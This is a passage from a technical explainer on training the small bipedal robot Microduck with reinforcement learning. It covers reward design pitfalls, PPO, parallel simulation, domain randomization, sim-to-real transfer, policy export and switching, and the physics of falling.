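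With the weights in the table, a robot that ignores the command and stands still gets three quarters of the walking robot's reward, with no risk of falling. Its speed error is 0.30, so it gets only 0.316 for matching speed. But it isn't turning, its posture is perfect and it avoids every penalty, so the sum is 4.316 and the reward is 0.086.

If the developer thinks the speed term is too strict and raises its tolerance from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second, the walking robot's sum rises to 6.06, but the stationary robot's rises to 6.09. Standing still is now the better strategy, and a good learning algorithm will find it. Nothing in the code would look like a mistake, because the formula still rewards walking at the right speed.

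A milder version of this problem may be common. When commanded to walk at 0.50 metres per second, arabellako22's policy averaged 0.258 and never fell in ten test runs. With a tolerance of 0.5, a robot that slow would still earn 79% of the points for matching speed. Weak motors or too little training could also make the robot slow, so it would take a second training run to establish whether the tolerance is the cause.

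Seeed Studio advises developers to watch the reward for the main task during training, not the total reward. The total can climb for hours because the robot is moving more smoothly and slipping less, even if it never performs the intended movement. In the example above, a developer watching the points for matching speed would see at once that the robot was standing still.

The guide also warns that a sign error can turn a penalty into a reward. Suppose a function for foot slip already returns a negative number, such as −0.3, and the developer gives it a weight of −0.1 because it is a penalty. The product is +0.03, so the robot is rewarded for slipping. Developers can avoid this by checking how neighbouring tasks in the code handle the sign, then confirming in the training log that the weighted term is negative.

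Penalties that outweigh the positive terms can make falling over as quickly as possible the best policy. If an average step scores −0.05, an attempt lasting 1,000 steps totals −50, while one that ends in a fall after 20 steps totals −1.

A heavy penalty for falling has the opposite effect. In the talk *Deployment Ready RL*, a speaker from the robotics company Humanoid shows a two-legged robot crossing obstacles with many small, hesitant steps, a fault the company calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome". The speaker suggests that falling carries the largest penalty in training, so the robot learns to put staying upright above everything else. This is plausible. Suppose longer steps would earn an extra 0.5 points per second. If the penalty for a fall is 10 points, longer steps are worth taking as long as they raise the chance of falling in any second by less than 5 percentage points. If the penalty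 is 100 points, the limit is half a percentage point, and a robot that is still learning can hardly take a long step that safely.

A fall lowers the robot's score even without a penalty, because it ends the attempt. At 0.148 points per step, a robot that falls with ten seconds left misses out on 74 points. Adding a large penalty punishes the same fall twice.

HannesVonEssen's running policy has a different gap between what the reward measures and what the owner might expect. Its speed objective rewards forward progress, so the speed command pushes the robot to go faster but doesn't cap its speed, and he warns owners not to start with the full simulation command on a real robot. The robot also runs in curves, and after ten seconds its heading was off by 60° on average, which a steady drift of only 6° per second would produce. The reward for turning rate is tolerant enough that such a drift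 barely changes it, and the policy cannot detect the accumulated error because none of its 61 input numbers gives its heading. A separate program that tracked the heading could send small turning commands to correct it, but this policy was trained on turning commands only up to 0.05 radians per second, or about 3° per second.

To find that gait, HannesVonEssen had to weaken the penalties for posture, slipping and abrupt actions, switch off pose tracking, and train on flat ground without pushes. Strict penalties at the start can make almost any attempt at running score worse than standing. He added disturbances in stages only after the robot could run. Seeed Studio recommends a similar order for new movements.

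Researchers have tried using language models to write rewards. One system, Eureka, has a model write reward code from a task description, then revise it after each round of training. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) object that such systems rely on coarse feedback, such as the robot's success rate. Suppose a simulated humanoid is meant to push a package gently but kicks it instead. A success rate that counted only where the package ended up would miss the problem, though a person watching the video would notice it immediately.

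Menlo's *Reward Design* argues that the actuator model, the timing and the choice of observations mattered more than the reward for the two-legged robot Asimov. Changing the reward alone never produced a walking policy that worked on the hardware. The reward may still be important for Microduck, but Asimov's example is a good reason to stop adjusting the reward weights once the twin walks well and to look for errors in the twin.

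### One round of PPO

Microduck's developers train its policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The PPO code comes from the RSL-RL library. *RSL-RL* (2025) describes the library as deliberately compact, with a few widely used algorithms that robotics researchers can easily modify. PPO trains the policy together with the critic, the network that predicts future reward.

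Each round begins with every simulated robot following the current policy for a short time, commonly 24 steps, to collect experience. For each joint, the policy gives the centre of a bell curve, and the algorithm draws the actual output at random from that curve, so the robot tries things it wouldn't otherwise do. After training, the software on the real robot uses the centre.

At each step, mjlab applies the action, runs the physics and checks whether the robot has fallen. It then calculates the reward and puts fallen robots back on their feet. At intervals it draws a new command or gives a robot a push, and then it assembles the next observation. A policy is reliable only for commands it has practised. A random draw from a range of speeds will almost never be exactly zero, so HannesVonEssen gave 3% of his simulated robots a command of zero to teach them to stand still.

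The algorithm next has to work out which actions were good. A high reward isn't enough to tell, since a robot that is already walking well gets high rewards whatever it does at one particular step. PPO therefore compares what happened with what the critic expected. The critic's estimate, V, is for the discounted sum of future rewards,

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount γ is slightly less than 1. With the common choice of 0.99, a reward one second away counts for 0.61 of an immediate one. The surprise at step t is

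δ_t = r_t + γ V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

where o_t is the observation at that step. Suppose the critic expected 9.00, the robot received 0.12 and the critic now expects 9.20. The surprise is 0.12 + 0.99 × 9.20 − 9.00 = 0.228. The step went better than expected, perhaps because a foot landed in a good place.

The effect of an action may only appear several steps later, so the algorithm also counts later surprises, with decreasing weight:

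A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

A_t is the advantage of the action, and λ is a second setting, often 0.95. If the next two surprises are 0.10 and −0.05 and the robot's turn ends there, the advantage is 0.228 + 0.094 − 0.044 = 0.278. With a smaller λ, the advantage depends more on the critic, which may be wrong, while a larger λ makes it depend more on what happened afterwards, which includes a good deal of luck.

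The critic matters a lot here because 24 steps last less than half a second. If a robot has just started to tip over when those steps end, only the critic's low estimate signals that the last few actions were bad. The critic never runs on the real robot, so developers can give it information that the policy lacks, such as the robot's true speed. Mjlab supports separate observations for the two networks.

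The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Too large a change is risky because the experience came from the old policy and is a poor guide to how a very different one would behave. After one bad update, the robots might all fall within a few steps, leaving hardly any walking to learn from in the next round.

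PPO limits this by comparing the new policy with the old one. For an action a and observation o, the ratio is

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

where π stands for the probability density that a policy gives to the action. A ratio of 1.5 means that the action has become one and a half times as likely. The algorithm then maximises the average, over all the steps it collected, of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

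The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or between 0.8 and 1.2 with the usual ε of 0.2. Before this stage, the algorithm usually rescales the advantages to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an advantage of 2 means an unusually good action.

| Advantage A | Ratio ρ | ρ · A | Clipped ratio · A | Smaller of the two | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
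| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | makes the action still more likely |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | makes the action less likely |

In the second row, the good action is already more than 20% more likely than before. Increasing its probability further would not raise the score, so this step stops influencing the update. The same happens in the third row, where a bad action has already become much less likely. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, probably as a side effect of another change. The formula keeps the full penalty in this case so that the algorithm can correct the error.

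For a sense of scale, suppose the old policy's bell curve for an ankle was centred on 0.10 radians with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the output it drew was 0.30. That turned out well. If the algorithm moves the centre to 0.14 and leaves the other joints alone, the ratio becomes

exp(−0.16² / (2 × 0.20²)) / exp(−0.20² / (2 × 0.20²)) ≈ 1.20

A shift of 0.04 radians, or 2.3°, is therefore enough to reach the limit, so a gait develops through thousands of small corrections. The ratio for a whole action is the product of the ratios for its 14 joints, so if all the joints shifted by similar amounts, each could move only about 0.15°.

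The clip removes the reason to push the ratio further, but doesn't prevent it from going further. All the actions depend on the same 170,000 or so settings, so an adjustment made for one step can push another step's ratio well beyond 1.2. Many versions of PPO therefore also monitor how much the whole policy has changed, and make smaller adjustments when it changes too fast.

The algorithm goes through the collected steps several times in small batches. It also trains the critic to predict the rewards more accurately. Then it discards the steps, and the robots begin the next round with the new policy.

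### Why thousands of robots train at once

In one round, 4,096 robots take 24 steps each, for a total of 98,304 steps, or about 33 minutes of simulated walking. A single robot could produce the same amount by walking for 33 minutes, but its experience would be less useful because its successive steps are very similar. At any moment, the 4,096 robots are at different points in their stride and following different commands, and some are about to fall. The average over such a varied group is a more reliable guide to which changes help.

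The Duck Together run of 6,000 rounds took about 1 hour 59 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card for home computers. At 24 steps per round, the simulated experience comes to

4,096 × 24 × 6,000 / 50 ≈ 11.8 million seconds

or about 137 days. The computer therefore produced experience some 1,650 times faster than a real robot could, and each round, including the update of the networks, took about 1.2 seconds.

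Each robot walked for 48 minutes of simulated time during those two hours, so each was simulated at less than half of real speed. All the gain came from running so many at once. Graphics processors suit this because they are good at doing the same calculation on many sets of numbers.

Mjlab saves further work by recording the sequence of operations for a simulation step once and replaying it, so the main processor doesn't have to issue each instruction again. It also lets the simulator and the learning code share the graphics card's memory, which avoids copying 98,304 steps of data between them every round.

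Other owners have used shorter runs. Like neil-jo, arabellako22 stopped after 4,000 rounds with 4,096 robots, which is about 91 days of experience under the same assumption.

Fabre trained a gait for uneven ground from scratch in *microduck-rough-walk-g* instead of fine-tuning the official one. Training for uneven ground also requires terrain in the simulation. In mjlab, a developer can lay out a grid of stairs, slopes and bumps in order of difficulty, and the framework moves robots to harder rows as they improve. A robot that started on the steepest row would only fall and learn little. The file behind alpha_walking, the official walking policy, was originally named BEST_alpha_walking_rough, so Pollen probably trained it on more than a flat floor.

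Owners whose computers have less memory can simulate fewer robots. Seeed Studio suggests reducing the number from 4,096 to 2,048, then to 1,024 and 512. It used 2,048 for a full training run on a small Nvidia Jetson computer with 16 GB of memory. Halving the number of robots halves the experience collected in each round, which makes the updates noisier unless the developer collects more steps per robot. Before any long run, Seeed Studio recommends a test of five rounds with 64 robots to catch errors in the code within about a minute.

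Training on this scale became popular after *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics card and taught it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Microduck takes two hours because a two-legged robot is harder to balance and its detailed servo model adds calculations to every physics step.

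Companies have since used the same approach for full-sized humanoids. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes thousands of simulated copies of its Figure 02 robot, each with slightly different physical properties, gathering years of experience in a few hours. The company ran the resulting policy on real robots without further tuning.

Other researchers are trying to make robots learn from far less experience, so that they can train in the real world without a twin. PPO wastes data by discarding it after every round, whereas algorithms such as CrossQ store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. *Gait in Eight* (2025) reports that a real four-legged robot learned to walk with CrossQ in about eight minutes, and learned to move in any direction on command. Some earlier attempts at training on the robot had achieved only crawling gaits and needed a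 powerful laptop for the computation.

Eight minutes of training on the real robot would fit easily into one charge of Microduck's battery, and the resulting policy would have no simulation errors to overcome. But a two-legged robot falls far more often while it is learning, and calculating the reward requires its walking speed. The simulator supplies the twin's true speed at every step. A real Microduck has no sensor that measures speed directly, so an owner would need an external camera or a reliable way to estimate it before training could begin.

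## Moving a trained policy onto the real robot

PPO reinforces any movement that earns reward on the twin, including movements that work only because the twin is slightly wrong. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a gait that pushes off hard earns extra reward in simulation but makes the real robot slip on a kitchen floor.

Delay causes a similar problem. Suppose a joint is 1° from where it should be, and the policy corrects some fraction of the error at every step. The table shows the remaining error in degrees, first when the policy reacts to the current reading and then when each reading is one step old.

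| Correction per step | Delay | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the error | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All of the error | one step | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter | none | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| A quarter | one step | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

When there is no delay, the ideal policy corrects a joint's whole error at each step. With a delay of one step, the same policy makes the joint swing back and forth forever, repeating every six steps. At 50 steps a second, that is a tremor of about eight cycles per second. A simulated twin without the delay would still give this policy the highest score.

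The usual defence is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy tolerates a range of them. If ξ stands for one set of properties, such as a battery voltage and a floor friction, training looks for the policy π with the highest

J(π) = average of R(π, ξ) over many random draws of ξ

where R is the total reward for an attempt. A movement that depends on one exact value of friction scores badly on all the simulated robots with a different value.

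Peng and colleagues helped establish the method in 2017 with *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target in a simulation with varying dynamics, and the policy then worked on a real arm. Their policy had a memory, so it could use earlier observations to adapt to the arm it was controlling. Microduck's networks have no memory and choose each action using only the current 61 numbers, which include the previous action, so one way of moving has to suit nearly the whole range of dynamics.

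### What Microduck's training varies

HannesVonEssen lists the settings that his running policy keeps from Microduck's walking recipe.

| Quantity | Range | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 6.5 to 8.2 V | Charge level |
| Voltage sag | grows with load | Resistance of the battery and wires |
| Delay of motor commands | 3 to 6 physics steps | Communication and servo electronics |
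| Delay of inertial readings | 0 to 1 step | Sensor timing |
| Delay of joint speeds | 1 control step | Time taken to measure speed |
| Foot friction | 0.7 to 1.3 | Different floors |
| Mass and inertia of the trunk | ±5% | Errors in the model, small differences between robots |
| Rotor inertia | ±10% | Differences between servos |
| Gear friction | ±10% | Differences between servos, wear |
| Error in joint angles | ±0.015 radians | Calibration |
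| Tilt of the inertial unit | up to 6° | Imprecise mounting |

The policy's inputs also contain random noise during training.

According to BAM's *mjlab (MuJoCo GPU)*, the simulator picks a random battery voltage for each robot at the start of training and keeps it fixed throughout, even when the robot falls and starts again. Some robots therefore train entirely on a nearly empty battery. The policy's 61 inputs don't include the voltage, so the policy can detect a weak battery only indirectly, when the joints lag further behind their targets.

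In mjlab, BAM calculates voltage sag from the current that the battery supplies, instead of from the servos' torques alone:

V_eff = V_in − R_drop · I

I = max(0, Σ dᵢ τᵢ / k_t)

R_drop is the resistance of the battery and wires, and dᵢ and τᵢ are the duty cycle and torque of servo i. The duty cycle matters because a motor running at half duty cycle takes current from the battery only half the time. A braking joint returns some current, which the other joints can use, but the max function prevents braking from raising the voltage above the battery's. BAM's documentation uses resistances of 0.05 to 0.15 ohms as an example. If the servos together draw 3 amperes, the loss is 0.15 to 0.45 volts.

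This calculation covers only the joints in one group of settings, but the real servos all share one battery. If a developer puts the legs and neck in separate groups, each group gets its own voltage drop, and both drops are too small.

With mjlab's usual physics step of 5 milliseconds, the command delay is 15 to 30 milliseconds. The longest delay is one and a half times the interval between decisions, so the policy may send its next command before the last one has taken effect. Such delays matter more for a small robot because it falls faster. A body tipping over like an upright stick leans further and further, roughly in proportion to

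exp(t / √(l/g))

where t is time, l the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If Microduck's centre of mass is 15 cm above the floor, its lean grows by 27% in 30 milliseconds. For a humanoid with its centre of mass at 90 cm, the figure is 10%.

The range for foot friction leaves out slippery floors. A coefficient of 0.7 means that a foot starts to slide when the sideways force reaches 70% of the force pressing it down. One recent study trained Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot with coefficients as low as 0.3. Menlo's *Domain Randomization* gives 1.0 to 1.5 for its own robot. These numbers are only roughly comparable because simulators combine the friction of foot and floor in different ways. Still, polished tiles may well be outside the conditions Microduck trained for.

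Too much grip can also be a problem, because a foot that would normally slide a little may catch instead. HannesVonEssen tested his running policy with friction of up to 1.8, along with pushes and other disturbances, and 17 of 512 simulated robots fell. With the same disturbances but without the extra grip, 6 fell.

A sensor error of 0.015 radians at the hip moves the foot by 1.8 mm, nearly as much as a degree of backlash. The tilt of the inertial unit matters far more. A robot that levelled itself using a sensor mounted 6° off would lean by 6°, which would shift its centre of mass 1.6 cm horizontally if that centre is 15 cm above the ground. Training with many different tilts teaches the policy not to rely too heavily on one exact gravity reading.

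HannesVonEssen himself chose how strong the simulated pushes would be for the running policy. Each push is a sudden change in the robot's speed. He first limited this change to 0.03 metres per second, then raised the limit to 0.06 and later 0.10. Over the same stages, he shifted the trunk's centre of mass by up to 3, then 5, then 8 mm.

By comparison, Menlo uses pushes of around 0.5 metres per second. After a push of speed v, a robot has to step roughly v · √(l/g) further to avoid falling, where l is the height of its centre of mass. Taking l as 15 cm again for Microduck, a push of 0.10 metres per second requires an extra 1.2 cm. A push of 0.5 metres per second would require an extra 6 cm, which is very long for a robot with 12 cm legs.

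### The cost of a wide range

Training maximises the average score across simulated conditions, so a wide range of conditions can make the policy cautious. Suppose long strides score 100 on a normal floor and 20 on a slippery one, while short strides score 75 on both. If one simulated floor in five is slippery, long strides average 84, and the robot learns to take them. If two in five are slippery, long strides average only 68, and the robot learns to take short strides everywhere. An owner whose floors are all carpeted might get no benefit from this caution.

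The quarter correction in the first table has the same drawback. It settles with or without the delay, but on a robot without a delay it leaves 18% of the error after six steps, while the full correction removes all of it in one.

A policy can partly avoid this trade-off if it can detect the conditions it is in. But Microduck senses a slip only after the slip has begun, so it can't shorten its steps in advance on a slippery floor.

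Wide ranges also make early learning harder, because the robot has to cope with pushes when it can barely stand. Adding the disturbances in later stages of training avoids this.

Menlo also links each range to a known cause. For example, it varies the joints' zero positions by 0.02 radians to account for calibration errors, and delays observations by up to two steps to account for timing jitter on the robot's communication bus. It deliberately holds some quantities fixed. This keeps a developer from widening every range in the hope that something will help.

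### Randomizing or measuring

Measuring the right value is the alternative to covering a range. It is especially useful when the first guess is poor, since a narrow range around a bad guess doesn't contain the true value.

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) adjusted eight simulated motor properties until the simulation matched recordings of the real Spot robot. Two were friction values and six described the limits on torque and speed. The search began with no joint friction and a torque limit of 70 newton-metres. It ended with friction of 0.008 newton-metres at the hips and 0.180 at the knees, and torque limits of about 97 newton-metres in one direction and 109 in the other. Varying the starting values by 10% would not have reached any of these four values, because the friction would have stayed at zero and the torque limit would have risen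 to at most 77.

After retraining with the fitted values, Spot ran at 5.2 metres per second on an outdoor track. The earlier policy had reached 3.7 or 3.8 (the paper gives both figures), and Spot's standard controller reaches at most 1.6. The new policy could also run with all four feet briefly off the ground, a gait that had previously failed on the real robot.

The experiment compares a fitted motor model with an unfitted one. It doesn't include a policy trained with widely varying motor properties, so it can't show whether measuring those properties works better than randomizing them. Miller and colleagues also made small changes to the reward when they retrained, which might account for part of the gain. They still pushed the robot and randomized other things, including the terrain, the floor's friction and the body's mass, but kept joint friction and torque limits fixed.

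*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using a robot that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which magnets under the board move the players' pieces. The researchers first trained policies in simulation with ideal motors and domain randomization. These policies failed immediately on the real robot because it couldn't carry out their commands. The researchers then recorded the real motors for about 12.5 minutes and trained a small neural network to predict their response from the last ten steps of commands and speeds. Policies trained with this motor model worked on the real robot, even without domain randomization.

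Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that an accurate motor model mattered more for their robot than broad randomization. That fits the evidence, but their robot slides on fixed rails, can't fall over, and plays on the same board every time. A walking robot has to walk on new floors, and a policy trained on a single value of friction would probably do badly on some of them. The comparison also didn't include ideal motors with randomization ranges chosen to imitate the effects that ideal motors leave out, which might have done better than standard randomization.

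Failing to randomize an important property can also hurt performance on the real robot. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a separate robot task, policies performed much worse on the real robot when training followed the usual practice of not varying static friction, the friction that holds a joint still. Microduck's motor model includes extra friction near standstill, and its recipe varies gear friction by 10%.

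For Microduck, it makes sense to measure properties that stay nearly constant, such as the resistance of an XL330's motor. Battery charge and the room the robot will walk in can't be known in advance, so conditions like these are better randomized in simulation. The walking recipe roughly does this. It uses a fitted servo model, varies the model's friction over narrow ranges, and varies the battery and the floor over wider ones.

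### Saving the policy as a file

After training, an export program extracts the network from the checkpoint and saves it as an ONNX file. Seeed Studio advises developers to always use the project's own export program because it also saves the observation normalizer.

The normalizer puts the 61 numbers on a common scale. Joint speeds may vary by several radians per second, while the sideways parts of the gravity arrow stay close to zero, and networks learn more easily from inputs of similar size. For each number x, the calculation is

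x′ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the number's average during training and σ its standard deviation.

A file without this step still produces actions, but they are wrong. Suppose the forward part of the gravity arrow had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in training. When the robot leans forward by 10°, the reading is 0.17, and the network should receive 1.7. Without the normalizer it receives 0.17, which normally means a lean of 1°, so it hardly corrects the lean. For a joint speed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the network overreacts instead. A reading of 3 radians per second should become 1, but the network receives 3 and responds as if the joint were moving at 9 radians per second.

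Applying the normalizer twice is just as bad. It turns the 10° lean into a value of 17, far beyond anything in training. This is why neil-jo tells users, in the instructions for a Microduck policy, to "feed raw observations".

The robot's software would accept either faulty file because it checks only the number of inputs and outputs. This check catches some mistakes, such as loading an old policy with 51 inputs, and the error message gives both sizes. *Policies* contrasts this with "a robot moving in ways nobody could explain". But a file would still pass if its inputs were in the wrong order or if it had been trained with a different output scale.

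Checking that the exported network's outputs are finite and varied also has the same weakness, because a network without its normalizer would pass. For the walking policy in *Microduck flat-walking PPO*, arabellako22 confirmed that the outputs passed this check and also ran the ONNX file in the simulator, which is a better test. If the checkpoint walks in simulation but the exported file falls, the fault lies in the export or in how the testing program prepares the inputs, rather than in the physics.

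### The control loop on the robot

A program called robotd runs the policies on Microduck. It is one of a set of background programs, written in Rust, that also handle the radios, camera and depth sensor, according to Gear Live (2026). The processor has four ARM Cortex-A55 cores running at 1.8 GHz, similar to those in a cheap TV box.

Every 20 milliseconds, the software has to read the sensors, assemble the 61 numbers, run the network and send new target angles to the servos. Each servo keeps turning towards its target until the next one arrives.

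The network takes up very little of this time. It has about 170,000 settings, so one decision needs roughly 170,000 multiplications and as many additions. A core that completed one of each per clock cycle would finish in about a tenth of a millisecond. Communication with the servos and sensors probably takes much longer, since the software has to exchange data with 15 motors. The delays simulated in training have to cover this time as well as the servos' response time.

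For the same reason, Microduck doesn't need the processor's AI accelerator to walk. A policy that used camera images would need many more calculations.

Miller and colleagues measured the delay on Spot by timing how long a motor took to confirm a command, and used a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds in their simulation. An owner could measure Microduck's delay in a similar way, by timing the gap between the software sending a target and the joint starting to move. If the delay turned out to be 18 to 22 milliseconds, training could use that range instead of 15 to 30, and the policy could probably make firmer corrections.

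### Switching policies while the robot moves

All of Microduck's policies have the same inputs and outputs, so robotd can switch between them from one step to the next. If the owner presses the kick button during a walk, the software gives the next observation to the kicking network. The official files are small enough for the robot to keep them all in memory.

The format of the 13 command numbers is fixed, but their meaning depends on the policy. The walking policy uses three of them for speed and turning. The policy for sitting and standing uses one to select the posture. The policy for picking things up takes the phase as its command, meaning how far the movement has progressed. The software therefore has to fill in the commands to suit the active policy, but the 48 numbers for the robot's own state need no such adjustment.

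Those numbers are equally useful to a recovery policy. When the robot is lying on its side, the gravity arrow points sideways relative to the body, and the joint angles show where its legs are. The walking policy would receive the same observation but would probably respond with useless leg movements, because training on flat ground ends an attempt soon after the robot tips over.

The configuration file refers to policies by role, not by training run, so Pollen can install a better gait without changing the settings on each robot. In roller-skate mode, a crouching network replaces the one for picking things up.

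Some policies, such as walking, run until the software stops them, while others finish by themselves. neil-jo's *microduck polite bow* describes a bow that finishes by itself after four seconds, or 200 decisions, with the robot standing again. Ending in a standing pose makes it easy to switch to another policy, because most policies can start from that pose.

Switching in the middle of a stride is riskier. A shared format guarantees that the new network can read the observation, but its training may never have included starting mid-stride. HannesVonEssen's running policy, for example, is meant to start from standing. If it takes over while the robot is on one foot and rocking sideways, its first few actions may be poor.

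The target joint angles can also jump when the robot switches policies. If the walking policy has been holding the knee 10° from its standing angle and the kicking policy starts by setting it to 35°, the target jumps by 25°. The servo's sudden movement could push the foot against the floor and throw the robot off balance. Developers can reduce the risk by training the new policy from many starting positions and speeds, including some taken from the middle of a walk. Alternatively, the software could wait until both feet are down before switching, or let the walking policy stop the robot first.

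Seeed Studio's demonstration loads seven official policies together, so developers can try switching between them in simulation. Pressing R during a walk starts the forward roll, and K and L trigger the two kicks. Someone who has trained a new kick can press the key at different points in the stride and see which ones make the simulated robot fall, before trying it on a real robot.

### Using recordings to correct the twin

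Pollen Robotics describes the work after transfer as seeing "what went wrong" and trying again. Watching the robot may be enough to notice a dragging foot, but recordings can help identify which part of the simulation is wrong.

Microduck's observations already contain much of the data needed to compare the real robot with the simulated one. Miller and colleagues compared the real and simulated Spot using joint angles, joint speeds and the policy's actions, which fill 42 of Microduck's 61 inputs. Saving every observation and action as four-byte numbers would take about 0.9 MB per minute of walking.

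Small errors build up during walking, so sending the commands from such a recording to the twin and comparing its movement with the real robot's works poorly. If the simulated foot lands a millimetre further forward, the body tilts slightly differently at the next step, and within a few seconds the two robots may be doing unrelated things. The twin would also have to start in exactly the same state as the real robot, including its height and speed, which the robot's sensors don't measure directly.

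Miller and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing how often different values occurred, without matching them moment by moment. They recorded Spot following four sequences of commands, five times each, and ran the same policy with the same commands in simulation. One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values in one set would have to move to match those in another. Suppose the real knee speeds are 1, 2 and 3 radians per second, and the simulated ones are 1, 3 and 5. Pairing them in order of size, regardless of when they occurred, gives differences of 0, 1 and 2. The distance is the average of these, 1 radian per second.

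The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, transforms two sets of data into a space with many more dimensions and compares their averages there. It can detect a difference between the sets even if their ordinary averages are equal.

A search algorithm called CMA-ES then looked for motor properties that made the distances small. In each of 100 rounds, it tried ten combinations of the eight values, compared the simulated results with the recordings, and chose new combinations close to the best ones. The researchers trained a new policy with the final values and put it on the robot. They could have repeated the process with new recordings, but doing it once was enough for a large improvement.

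Even in the corrected simulation, Spot's legs swung forward faster at high speed than they did on the real robot. The researchers attribute this to limits on how the robot distributes power to its motors, which their model left out. Adjusting the eight values couldn't fully make up for the omission. Voltage sag has a similar effect on Microduck, which is a good reason to model it before fitting anything else.

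Recordings also need enough variety to separate one cause from another. Suppose a servo that should produce 0.10 newton-metres produces only 0.08. The cause might be a weak battery or stiff gears, and a harder movement can distinguish between them. If the servo produces 0.24 when it should produce 0.30, it has again lost a fifth, which points to low voltage. If it produces 0.28, it has again lost 0.02, which points to constant friction. The XL330 has no torque sensor, so the developer would have to infer these torques from how quickly a known load moves.

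An owner can also compare the robot with the simulation without floor contact, by holding the robot in the air, playing a fixed series of leg movements and running the same series in simulation with the trunk held still. If the joint movements differ, the simulation's servo model, delay or leg mass is probably wrong. If they match in the air but not during walking, the contact with the floor is a more likely cause.

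If the physical equations can't be made to fit, a developer could instead train a motor model on recordings, as KlaskTron does. Making the same 12.5 minutes of recordings would use about a fifth of Microduck's battery charge. The recordings would need to include low and high battery voltages and movements under load, because a learned motor model is reliable only in conditions similar to those in its recordings.

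Values fitted to one robot also reflect that robot's quirks. They may suit an owner who wants the best gait from their own Microduck, but Pollen needs values that work for every robot it ships, so it would have to record data from several robots. The differences between those robots would show how wide the training ranges need to be.

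## Falling and getting back up

Even with a policy that transfers well, the robot will sometimes fall. Subburaman (2023) points out that a two-legged robot has a higher centre of mass and a smaller area under its feet than a robot with four or six legs, and Microduck's owners will also expose it to chair legs, pets and deliberate shoves. Delangue told Fried that these robots should teach people that "robots can fail and make mistakes", and that designers should allow for it. To be ready for falls, a robot has to hit the floor without breaking and then carry on without anyone's help.

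### Why small falls do little damage

When a robot of mass m topples and its centre of mass drops by a height h, the fall releases an energy of

E = m · g · h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For Microduck, with a mass of 0.8 kg and a centre of mass about 15 cm above the floor, that is about 1.2 joules. A 35 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 70 cm releases about 240 joules, or 200 times as much. The Unitree G1, which appears in much of the research on falling, is roughly that heavy. Both figures are slightly too high, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still a few centimetres above the floor.

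The larger robot also has more material to absorb the energy, so the risk of damage doesn't grow 200-fold. The average force of the impact is

F = E / d

where d is the distance over which the body comes to a stop as its shell bends and the floor gives way. If Microduck stops within 2 mm, the force is about 590 newtons, or 75 times its weight. An exact scale model 4.7 times as tall would also hit the floor with 75 times its own weight, because its stopping distance would grow in proportion. But weight grows with the cube of a robot's size, while the cross-section that carries the load grows only with the square. Every part of the larger robot would therefore be under 4.7 times as much stress.

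Microduck's weakest parts are probably the gears in its servos. When a foot strikes the floor, the impact pushes the leg's joints backwards. The gear ratio greatly increases the rotor's inertia at the joint, so the rotor resists this motion and the gear teeth take much of the shock, even when the motor is off. Pollen Robotics sells a $119 developer pack with three spare motors, motor cables, a screwdriver and screws, so it presumably expects owners to replace a few motors. It doesn't say how many falls a servo can withstand.

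The head, which contains one of Microduck's two inertial units, also hits the floor hard in a fall. When a uniform stick of length L topples about its foot, its tip hits the floor at √(3gL). For a stick 25 cm long, that is 2.7 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for an object dropped from the same height.

All these figures are for a fall on the floor. Pollen also promotes the robot as small enough for a desk, but the walking policy cannot detect the desk's edge. If the robot walks off a desk 75 cm high, its centre of mass drops by about 90 cm and the fall releases 7 joules, six times as much as a fall on the floor.

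### Less time to react

A small robot also falls faster. The time it takes a toppling robot's lean to become 2.7 times as large, T = √(h/g), is about 0.12 seconds for Microduck and 0.27 seconds for the 35 kg humanoid. Microduck's policy makes a decision every 20 milliseconds, so it gets about 6 decisions in that time. The humanoid would get about 13 at the same rate.

Suppose both robots start at rest with a lean of 3° and do nothing to correct it. The formula θ = 3° · cosh(t / T) gives a lean of 37° after 0.40 seconds for Microduck and after 0.86 seconds for the humanoid. The formula treats each robot as a weight on top of a light stick. A real body falls somewhat more slowly because its mass is more spread out.

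Microduck is likely to fall more often than a large robot with equally good control, but each fall does much less damage. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), a paper on teaching a two-legged robot to fall softly, argues that making controllers more cautious doesn't guarantee that the robot stays up and can severely limit what it does. The caution may still be worthwhile on a large humanoid, but a designer can train Microduck to walk with a livelier gait and accept occasional falls, provided that the robot can get up.

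### How the robot detects a fall

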